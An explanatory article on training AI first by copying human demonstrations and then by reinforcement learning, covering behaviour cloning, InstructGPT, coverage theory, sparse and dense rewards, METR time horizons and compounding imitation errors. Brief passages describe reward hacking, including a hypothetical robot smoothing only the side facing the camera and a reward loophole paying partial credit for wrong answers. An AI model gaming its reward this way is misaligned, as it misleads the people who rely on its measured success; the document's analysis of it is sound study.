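# Learning from People Before Learning Alone: Demonstrations, Reliability and Efficiency in Training AI

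## What does it mean to learn from people first and alone later?

Many AI systems learn in two stages. They first copy recorded human behaviour. For example, a robot arm reproduces the movements of a person who steered it, or a language model reproduces human prose. The systems then make their own attempts, and further training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. Developers of robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and chatbots have used versions of this sequence. Proponents argue that a system should learn from people before it learns alone, and that the first stage should be reliable and require little human effort.

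A robot can learn to fold shirts first from a person and then alone. The person uses a pair of controls to steer the robot's two arms through, say, three hundred folds, while a computer stores the camera images and the grippers' movements. Each stored fold is a demonstration, a record of someone doing a task as a sequence of situations and the action taken in each. Engineers train a neural network on the demonstrations until it produces similar movements from similar images. That network is the robot's policy, the learned rule that gives a system's action, or the probability of each action, in a situation. The robot then folds more shirts without the person. A program compares each result with a picture of a neat fold and gives the attempt a reward, a number that scores what happened (here 1 for a neat fold and 0 for anything else). Training on these rewards shifts the policy towards the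 movements that earned a 1.

The part with the operator is called the demonstration stage. In the autonomous stage that follows, nobody supplies the right action any longer, though "alone" is a slight exaggeration because people still choose the reward, lay out the shirts and free a jammed gripper.

A robot's "situation" is also hard to describe in full. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, define the state of a system as the smallest set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will behave. They note that a flexible body may need infinitely many such variables, and a shirt is very flexible. The robot never has the full state, so its policy has to act on camera images, in which a sleeve may be hidden under the rest of the shirt.

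### Copying and practising as formulas

Imitation learning means training a policy to act as a demonstrator acted. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, the supervised prediction of the demonstrator's next action. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $D$ for the stored pairs of situation and action. Behaviour cloning is then the problem

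$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

or, in words: maximise the summed log-probability of the actions that the demonstrator took.

Suppose the operator repeatedly encounters a shirt lying face down with its left sleeve out, and grips the cuff eight times out of ten and the shoulder seam twice. A policy that gave each grip a probability of 0.5 would score 10 × ln 0.5, or about −6.9. A policy that gave the cuff 0.8 and the seam 0.2 would score about −5.0, and no other split does better. The clone therefore learns to use each grip as often as the operator did, and its score doesn't depend on whether the shirt ended up folded.

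Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy on its own attempts, by making rewarded behaviour more likely. If $\tau$ stands for one whole attempt and $r(s_t,a_t)$ for the reward at step $t$, the problem is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

or, in words: maximise the expected total reward of the attempts that the policy itself produces. Suppose now that the seam grip leads to a neat fold nine times in ten and the cuff grip only six times in ten. The cloned policy succeeds on 66% of these shirts (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9). The policy that maximises reward always takes the seam, and succeeds on 90%. Here practice turns the operator's occasional habit into the robot's regular one, and the robot overtakes its teacher.

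The two formulas are closer relatives than they look. In the simplest RL methods the computer estimates how to change $\theta$ from a batch of $N$ attempts, using

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R(\tau_i)$ is the total reward of attempt $i$ and $\nabla_\theta$ marks the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. These are the log-probabilities of behaviour cloning again, except that the actions are the robot's own and each attempt's reward weights them. If every attempt in the batch scores zero, the whole sum is zero and the policy stays where it was.

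### How language models fit

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human writing. In the first formula, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same formula, but the pretrained model now learns to reproduce chosen example answers written by people or other models. Both steps belong to the demonstration stage, which comes before RL.

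InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, is the standard historical example. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began by noting that predicting the next token of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions. They used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. They fitted it so that one answer's score minus another's equals the log-odds that a contractor would prefer the first answer.

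In the last step no human wrote or ranked anything. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an RL algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the model so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

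The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the policy that the demonstration stage produced. It is meant to stop the model from getting high scores with outputs for which the reward model poorly predicts what people like. The term with $\gamma$ continues behaviour cloning on the pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RL without it had lowered the model's results on several public language benchmarks. So even the practice stage of InstructGPT still relied on human data through the reward, the penalty and the pretraining text.

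The labellers liked the RL models best, followed by the fine-tuned model, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and raw GPT-3. They preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Most of these labellers had also supplied the training data. That would be a serious worry on its own, but a separate group of labellers who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

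The demonstrations also helped OpenAI collect prompts. Customers seldom sent instructions to raw GPT-3, so the contractors had to write the first prompts themselves. OpenAI then let customers try early models trained on demonstrations alone, and the customers' prompts became the main source for the later training steps. Without a model that could already imitate the demonstrations passably, OpenAI would have had few realistic prompts to train on.

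Ouyang and colleagues also noted that ranking and RL can alternate indefinitely, with new rankings of the current best model's answers each time. Developers of leading systems now routinely repeat the stages. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, went through two rounds of fine-tuning and two of RL. "First" and "later" describe the order within a round, and a system may return to examples after it has practised.

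Copying people is also more common than the term "imitation learning" suggests. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, observed that object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. He called imitation a dominant way of training and named RL as the most obvious exception. His examples are imitation in a looser sense than the robot's, though. A wrong label on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph, whereas a bad grip changes the shirt the robot has to handle next, so its errors can compound. Christiano thought that such methods might stop working as developers scaled them up, and that developers might then replace or augment them. The autonomous stage augments imitation in this way.

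### The argument in four premises

The case for people first rests on these claims:

1. Practice teaches little until the learner sometimes succeeds.
2. Mistakes made while practising can be costly.
3. Human behaviour carries norms that no written reward states.
4. What the first stage leaves behind shapes what practice starts from.

The conclusion is that a system should learn from people first, and that its builders should make this stage reliable and limit the human effort it takes. The premises come from several fields, including RL theory, robotics and AI alignment, and no single text seems to state the whole argument.

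A shirt-folding robot that began with random movements would almost never produce a neat fold. Every attempt would score zero, so the update would be zero too. If copying people first brings the robot to one success in five, practice can reinforce the successful attempts. Coverage is how much probability a policy gives to good behaviour, and it determines how often that behaviour occurs during practice.

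Mistakes do much more harm in some fields than in others. The robot might ruin some shirts, but a car that learned to brake by trial and error on a public road would kill people. A chess program does no harm when it loses a game, which is one reason to expect the argument to be weaker for games.

The claim about norms is the one most closely related to AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a class of accidents caused by a wrong objective function. These include harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing what its designers intended. The robot's reward depends on how the finished fold looks, and does not penalise pulling off buttons, sweeping a cup from the table or folding the shirt that somebody has just laid out to wear. The operator avoided all of these without a written list, so the demonstrations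 show how to fold without doing them. In the 2016 piece, Christiano already thought it was hard to define a reward that produces a particular desired behaviour outside very simple domains. It is still hard, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports that RL has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

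However, demonstrations show only the norms of the people who gave them, and only those norms that the recorded situations called for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged the first limit, writing that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. They did not claim to have captured human values in general.

What a model learns alone depends on its starting point. The KL penalty in InstructGPT makes this dependence explicit by penalizing the model for every departure from its fine-tuned behavior. Even without a penalty, if the operator never grips the seam during demonstrations, the policy will rarely try it, and practice may then fail to discover that gripping the seam works better.

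Some of the premises support the conclusion better than others. To succeed early, a learner needs a tolerable starting policy, but people are only one source of it; engineers can also set easier tasks first or reward partial progress. Much the same is true of limiting the harm from mistakes. Only the claim about norms specifically requires people. The case for a *reliable* first stage depends heavily on the claim about starting points, because if practice could repair any start equally well and at no risk, quick and sloppy copying would be enough.

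### What "reliable" and "efficient" can mean

Training is more efficient when it takes less human time, practice or computing to reach a given level of skill. For the robot, these are the operator's hours at the controls, the number of folds it attempts alone, and the processor time for training. InstructGPT's designers saved human time by having labellers rank several answers at once, since a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. They saved computing by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead of 175 billion, and training the larger one could also be unstable. One resource can also substitute for another. Labellers preferred a fully trained InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, so in their judgement a modest amount of human work outweighed a hundredfold difference in size.

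Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly, including in situations its examples did not show. In the simplest sense, it is a success rate, such as the share of ordinary shirts a robot folds neatly. It can also mean performing acceptably when the robot meets a hooded top, a shirt turned inside out or a room with different lighting, or avoiding rare, severe failures. A robot that folds 999 shirts perfectly and closes its gripper on a child's hand at the thousandth has an excellent success rate but is too dangerous to use in a home. Ruling out rare failures also takes many trials. After 300 attempts without one, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1%.

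What a system is trying to do is a separate question. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, a definition that concerns its motives rather than its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them is aligned even if the operator prefers oranges. By the same standard, a robot that tears a collar while trying to fold as its owner wishes is aligned but unreliable. A robot that smooths only the side facing the camera may earn its reward every time and still not be trying to do what its owner wants. More practice on the same reward would probably stop the first robot from tearing collars, but it would reinforce the second robot's habit of smoothing only the visible side. Christiano conceded that the definition is imprecise, because it is unclear how to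 apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and he thought it a mistake to infer a system's incentives from its training objective.

Even a measure based on plain success rates depends on the success rate required. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long skilled people need for each, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it is 80%. In May 2026 METR added a measurement of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic. Its 50% horizon was around sixteen hours, the point beyond which METR calls measurements with these tasks unreliable. According to the Forecasting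 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the 80% horizon for the same model and tasks was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about a fifth as long.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a sceptical commentary on the Mythos result, Gary Marcus objected that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliable performance, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in much the same way. That may well be right, but Marcus's objection is also about how long the horizons are now, not just how fast they grow. If the two Mythos figures are taken at face value and success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm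 of task length, the 99% horizon is roughly four minutes. This is an extrapolation from an untested assumption, not a measurement, but it gives an idea of how much shorter tasks may need to be before a model can be left to do them alone.

A single success rate also conceals how the successes fall. Two measures help here: pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If attempts at a task succeed independently with probability $p$, then

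$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

so that a robot with a pass@1 of 5% on some awkward garment has a pass@20 of about 64%. Across a mixture of tasks the average pass@1 does not settle pass@k. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Put the inconsistent third at one half, and the average pass@1 is 50% while the average pass@10 is about 67%. Had every task been a coin toss, pass@1 would still be 50% and pass@10 would exceed 99.9%. Retrying helps with inconsistency and does nothing for tasks outside a system's reach.

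METR has since changed its set of tasks, so the May figures are no longer its latest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the update in November. Newsroom America reports that it includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, the models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's own researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful.

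## Why is trial and error slow, and what do demonstrations save?

A short calculation supports the premise that practice teaches little until the learner sometimes succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and let $E$ be the average number of attempts up to and including the first success. The learner always makes one attempt, and with probability $1-p$ it fails and is back where it began, so

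$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \quad \text{which gives} \quad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

A robot that folds one shirt in a thousand neatly needs a thousand attempts on average to get its first reward. At two minutes a shirt, that takes 33 hours, and there is a 37% chance that none of the thousand attempts produces a neat fold. If the robot has already learned to fold one shirt in five neatly by copying a person, it needs only five attempts on average, which take ten minutes.

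Usually, $p$ is so small because the task is long. A task with ten steps and ten choices at each step has $10^{10}$, or ten billion, possible sequences of choices. If only one sequence is right and the reward comes at the end, a learner choosing at random would need ten billion attempts on average, which would take over 300 years at one attempt per second. Never repeating a failed sequence would only halve the average time, and doubling the task to twenty steps would square the number of sequences.

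A single demonstration shows the right choice at all ten steps. Even an imperfect copy helps a lot. A policy that picks the right choice 80% of the time at each step completes the whole sequence with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Most real tasks are easier than this example because they can be done in more than one way. There are many acceptable ways to fold a shirt or prove a theorem, and each of them raises $p$, but they are still usually a tiny fraction of everything the learner could do.

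### When every attempt in a group fails

Many RL methods for language models sample a group of answers to the same prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used a method of this kind, with 32 answers to each mathematics problem.

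Suppose a group has eight answers and one of them is right. The average reward is 1/8, and subtracting it gives the right answer +7/8 and each wrong one −1/8. If all eight are wrong, every difference from the average is zero, so the rewards don't change the policy. When each answer has probability $p$ of being right, this happens with probability $(1-p)^8$. That is 6% when $p$ is 0.3 but 92% when $p$ is 0.01, so at the lower success rate the computation spent generating and checking eight answers is usually wasted.

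Larger groups help, but when $p$ is 0.01, a group needs 69 answers to have an even chance of containing at least one success. A group in which every answer is right also has no differences to learn from, and at $p = 0.9$ this happens to 43% of groups of eight. Comparison therefore works best on tasks that the learner gets right some of the time. A game program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games, so it stays in this range without human help.

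### How much information an attempt carries

Information theory gives another way to count the cost. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A pass-or-fail result that comes out as a pass with probability $p$ carries, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit at $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0.08 bits at $p = 0.01$, because anyone could have predicted that failure.

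| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts to first success | Groups of eight in which all fail | Bits per attempt, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 43% | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 6% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.4% | 1 |

In the ten-step task, identifying the right sequence among ten billion takes about 33 bits of information. A single demonstration supplies all of them, about 3.3 per step, while a blind attempt supplies about four billionths of a bit.

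In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He had taught a machine of his own a few things this way, but considered the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He warned that if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing the text, as in Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would "feel very sore indeed" by the end. Turing concluded that the teacher also needed "unemotional" channels, and suggested giving orders in a symbolic language, which he expected to reduce greatly the number of rewards and punishments required. Demonstrations also reduce that number, by showing the pupil what to do.

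Language models learn far less per token from RL than from pretraining. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord estimated that a model can gain at most 16 bits from each token early in pretraining, and about 3 bits for most of it. An RL attempt may run to thousands of tokens and end in a single pass or fail. Thinking Machines estimated that RL provides roughly a thousand times less information per token. They also counted the attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL without supervised fine-tuning first. Its 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, add up to 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, those attempts provide no more information than about 1.8 million tokens of text at Ord's 3 bits per token, and pretraining runs use trillions of tokens.

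Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this argument. If RL supplies so little information, a model should need very few trainable parameters to store it. They froze a model with 8 billion parameters and trained only an add-on with about 3 million. In RL on mathematics problems, the add-on learned as well as full training did. In supervised learning on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and learned less well than full training. The result fits the argument, but it would also make sense if these tasks needed only a slight adjustment to what the model could already do.

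RL on language models often works fast, although the counting argument suggests it should be slow. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, reports strong gains in as few as ten training steps, and models that go from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds or a few thousand steps. The essay's explanation is that bits differ in value. Every bit from a correct reward concerns success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text concerns wording irrelevant to the task.

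This is a good reason not to treat a thousandfold difference in bits as a thousandfold difference in usefulness. The essay accepts that a first stage is still needed. On its account, RL can make changes that lie a few bits away from what the base model already does, but it could not teach a model language from scratch. Developers now often add "mid-training", a further round of next-token prediction on text that resembles the target task, so that enough attempts succeed when RL begins. Older game-playing systems had no such preparation, and some needed millions of hours of play to learn Atari games that a person picks up in minutes. Counting bits seems to be a better way to predict when practice will fail to start than how fast it will go once it has started.

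### Coverage as a measure of the starting point

The waiting time $1/p$ has a more general form. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measured a base model's coverage by the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy that RL could reach, allowing for the KL penalty. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over all answers $y$, of the best policy's probability of giving $y$ to the base model's. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the best policy always gives a single right answer, and the base model gives it with probability $p$, the coefficient is $1/p$. The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model to get a good one.

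With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, its probability can then rise to at most about 2%, however long training lasts.

Foster and colleagues asked whether a better method of exploring could make up for poor coverage. They counted reward checks (answers that a person or program has to score) separately from generated answers (which use computing power). Suitable methods can keep the number of reward checks low even when coverage is poor, but the number of generated answers still depends on coverage. In their setting, a learner must either check a fixed share of all possible answers, which is impractical for long texts, or generate a number of answers that grows at least in proportion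 to $C_{\text{cov}}$, up to a ceiling set by the penalty.

In the proof, one hidden answer earns a high reward, but the base model rarely gives it. The learner can try different settings of the policy's parameters until one happens to favour the hidden answer, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Otherwise, the learner has to keep drawing answers from the base model until the hidden one appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws.

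Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this limit. It draws many answers from the base model, but checks rewards only when a pair of answers differs in a way that earlier pairs did not. It uses those rewards to estimate the rewards of other answers, then filters the base model's output based on the estimates. It needs only a few reward checks, provided that the base model gives good answers often enough for the filter to find them.

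These are worst-case results for a simplified policy that resembles a language model in which training changes only the last layer. Real tasks may be easier than finding a single hidden answer. Under a further assumption about the best policy, Foster and colleagues showed that a learner can explore token by token, so the computation it needs depends on coverage at each token instead of over the whole answer. In the ten-step task with random choices, the coverage coefficient is ten at each step but ten billion for the whole sequence.

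### Why predicting text produces coverage

Nobody tells a model in pretraining to cover good answers, so whether next-token prediction gives RL a useful start is a separate question. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, answered it with a measure that looks at how often coverage fails:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

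In this formula, $\pi_D$ is the source of the training text, $\hat\pi$ is the trained model, and the probability is over prompts and answers drawn from the source. $\text{Cov}_N$ is the share of the source's answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the source is, so a lower value is better. In a method called Best-of-N, a model draws about $N$ answers to each prompt and a checker keeps the best. Chen and colleagues proved that a low $\text{Cov}_N$ is necessary and sufficient for this method to work well.

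Next-token prediction lowers $\text{Cov}_N$ because its score is a sum of logarithms. Each time the model gives a training answer $N$ times less probability than the source did, its score falls by the natural logarithm of $N$, which is about 6.9 when $N$ is 1,000. A model with many such failures would score worse than a faithful copy of the source, so training would not converge on it. $\text{Cov}_N$ averaged over the whole source shrinks as the training data grow, and part of the bound on it shrinks further as $N$ rises.

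The guarantee depends on the source including good answers, which Chen and colleagues assumed. A model trained on people who never solve a kind of problem gets no coverage of the solutions from them. Demonstrations that all follow one method can also make a policy more consistent but narrow the range of things it will try.

The prediction loss is a poor guide to coverage because it is an average. Suppose one model gives every answer in the source half the probability it should. Its average loss is 0.69 higher than the best possible. A second model matches the source exactly on 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% it gives the source's answers a thousandth of the probability it should. Its average loss is only 0.35 higher than the best possible, so it looks like the better model. But if the source always answers correctly, the first model will almost always find a correct answer within a hundred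 attempts per prompt, while the second will still fail on most of that 5%.

The loss can also make a model look much worse than it is. Suppose the source gives a certain answer one time in a thousand, and a training set of 500 examples happens not to include it. A model that simply matches the observed frequencies gives this answer a probability of zero, so its expected loss is infinite, even though it has lost only 0.1% of the source's answers. Chen and colleagues found something similar with long answers, where small errors at each token add up to a large total loss even when coverage remains good.

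Researchers tested the idea by training small models on a graph-reasoning task. The models' divergence from the source, which differs from the loss only by a constant, fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When the models had many attempts, coverage predicted pass@k better than divergence did. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore not always the best starting point for searching for a correct answer, which matters for deciding when to stop copying. A method that compared checkpoints with one another, and was designed to favour coverage, picked better models.

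### Changing coverage on purpose

Theory of this kind leaves open whether coverage controls the outcome when engineers train a language model by RL. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, August 2026) reports experiments that deliberately varied coverage. The task was to reproduce a film quotation about a box of chocolates exactly. The researchers used three versions of each of four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. They left one version unmodified, fine-tuned another on a mixture of 20% the target quotation and 80% other film quotations, and trained the third away from the target until it almost never produced it. They then trained every version by RL with a sparse reward, given only for the full quotation and reduced for extra text.

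| Model | Trained on the target: before → after RL | Unmodified: before → after RL | Trained away from it: before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Clay and colleagues estimated each rate from 10,000 samples, so a rate of 0.00% means that the true chance of success was probably below 0.03%. RL never made progress from that starting point. Qwen2-7B began at 3.52% and made no visible progress for about 40 training steps before it rose to nearly 100%. A long plateau is expected because, with groups of eight attempts, all eight would fail in about 75% of groups at a success rate of 3.52%, and in about 96% at 0.48%. The paper's text describes the unmodified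 Qwen3-1.7B as failing entirely, but its own figures show a rise from 0.48% to 10.0%, so it would be fairer to say that the model stalled.

Model size does not explain the pattern, since the largest model failed when it started at zero, while the smallest succeeded once fine-tuning had brought it to 8%. The versions trained to avoid the target sentence are weaker evidence, because they may differ in other ways from models that were never trained on it.

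A mathematics problem gave a similar result. It asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$, and the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 samples before RL and 10.2% after RL with a sparse reward. A version first fine-tuned on the correct answer went from 26.6% to 85.9%. These experiments covered only one quotation and one problem, but they changed the starting probability directly, which studies of finished models cannot do.

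### Could other signals replace the demonstrations?

If rewards come too rarely, engineers could use a dense reward, which gives partial credit for getting closer to the goal. Clay and colleagues also tried this. For the quotation, they scored each output by its edit distance from the target, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B then reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%. On the mathematics problem, partial credit raised the unmodified model from 3.9% to 92.2%, slightly above the version that had trained on the answer. Some of its solutions took different routes from the one in the fine-tuning data.

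In Clay and colleagues' experiments, partial credit from a dense reward let models learn from lower starting rates, but the starting rate still mattered. The large gains came from starting rates of 0.48% and 3.9%. Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.31% to only 7.0%, and Qwen3-8B, which started at zero, stayed there even with the dense reward. These results support a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model has a vanishingly small chance of producing.

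The dense rewards also needed a lot of prior knowledge. Edit distance requires the exact target, and anyone who has the target could train the model on it directly. For the mathematics problem, the team used a language model with 32 billion parameters to judge each attempt against five milestones, such as working out how $x$ and $y$ relate and noticing that the pair (0, 0) had been counted twice. Later milestones earned more, because otherwise a model might reach the easy milestones and stop. Attempts that repeated themselves without making progress lost 0.3, and attempts without a properly marked final answer lost 0.5.

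Someone had to solve the problem before writing this scheme, and it still had a loophole. The version trained away from the answer reached an average reward of about 0.6 but never gave 117. An attempt could earn exactly 0.6 by meeting all five milestones with a wrong final answer, or by answering 118, which results from counting (0, 0) twice.

Dense rewards are more worthwhile when progress is easy to measure. A sensor can measure how far a walking robot has moved, and Clay and colleagues point out that robotics researchers have used rewards of this sort to train complex movements from randomly initialised policies. It is much harder to quantify how close a half-folded shirt is to being folded.

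Exploration bonuses avoid the need to measure progress. The learner earns extra reward for reaching situations it has seldom visited, or for trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. No person has to show or describe the task. But new behavior isn't necessarily useful, and a learner could keep earning the bonus by crumpling a shirt in new ways without learning to fold it. According to the analysis by Foster and colleagues, one method with such a bonus, XPO, needs few reward checks even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to carry out its training step efficiently in general. They also proved that, in their setting, no method that explores only with ordinary policies of the kind it is training can be efficient in both reward checks and computing.

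Demonstrations can also guide exploration without dictating the final policy. In *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance*, Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot by RL and used demonstrations to shape the random variation in its actions. For each recorded situation, they compared the demonstrator's action with the action the robot would currently take, and made the variation larger in the directions where the two differed. They phased the variation out or switched it off as the robot improved.

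The experiments covered seven tasks with a simulated hand or arm, including opening a door and hanging a tool on a rack, with a reward only for finishing. The method matched or beat earlier methods that also learn from recorded data, by a factor of up to two or three, and its advantage was largest on the hardest tasks. Methods that kept pulling the robot back towards the demonstrators' actions did worse on several tasks, because copying and earning reward sometimes required different movements. The RL algorithm also used the recorded data as ordinary training examples, and some of the data for the hand tasks came from a cloned policy. The improvement therefore measures the benefit of better-aimed exploration for a learner that already uses demonstrations.

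## How reliable is a system that has only copied?

A copied policy with good coverage will sometimes succeed, but a system deployed straight after copying has to succeed nearly every time. Even a robot that will practise later must get through its first attempts without breaking anything. A copied policy's reliability depends largely on what happens after its first small mistake.

An early example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a modified Chevrolet van. His paper *ALVINN* describes a three-layer network, trained on simulated road images, that took input from a camera and a laser range finder and produced the direction in which the van should travel. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) reports that a later version could learn in under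 five minutes by watching a person drive, and that it drove on single-lane and multi-lane roads at up to 20 miles per hour.

A competent driver keeps the van near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no images of the road from the lane's edge and almost no examples of steering back. If a network trained on these recordings lets the van drift a little to the right, the camera shows a scene unlike those in the training data. The network is then more likely to err again, which takes the van even further from the situations in the recordings.

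Pomerleau created the missing examples with software. It shifted and rotated each camera image to show the road as it would look from a van that was off-centre or pointing slightly the wrong way. It then paired each altered image with a steering direction that would bring the van back to the driver's path, so the driver never had to swerve on purpose. This works for a road because simple geometry gives both the altered view and the right response. Nobody has an equally simple formula for how a half-folded shirt would look after a bad grip, or for how to correct the mistake.

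### How one slip leads to more

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors compound, and that the extra penalty from using a copy can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the copy would choose a different action at step $t$ of the demonstrator's own runs. Engineers can estimate the average of these chances, $\epsilon$, from demonstrations kept out of training.

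Until their first disagreement, the copy and the demonstrator pass through the same situations. The chance that the copy first slips at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the demonstrations may offer no guidance, and in the worst case the copy pays the full cost of 1 at each of the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi$ the copy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator, then

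$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\leq\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon T^2$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which is also the maximum for a run of 100 steps. A copy that agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time may therefore still fail completely. This happens if the copy always gets the first step wrong but gets the other 99 right on the demonstrator's runs. Its error rate on those runs is only 1%, but when it acts on its own, its first mistake keeps it from reaching the situations it would have handled correctly.

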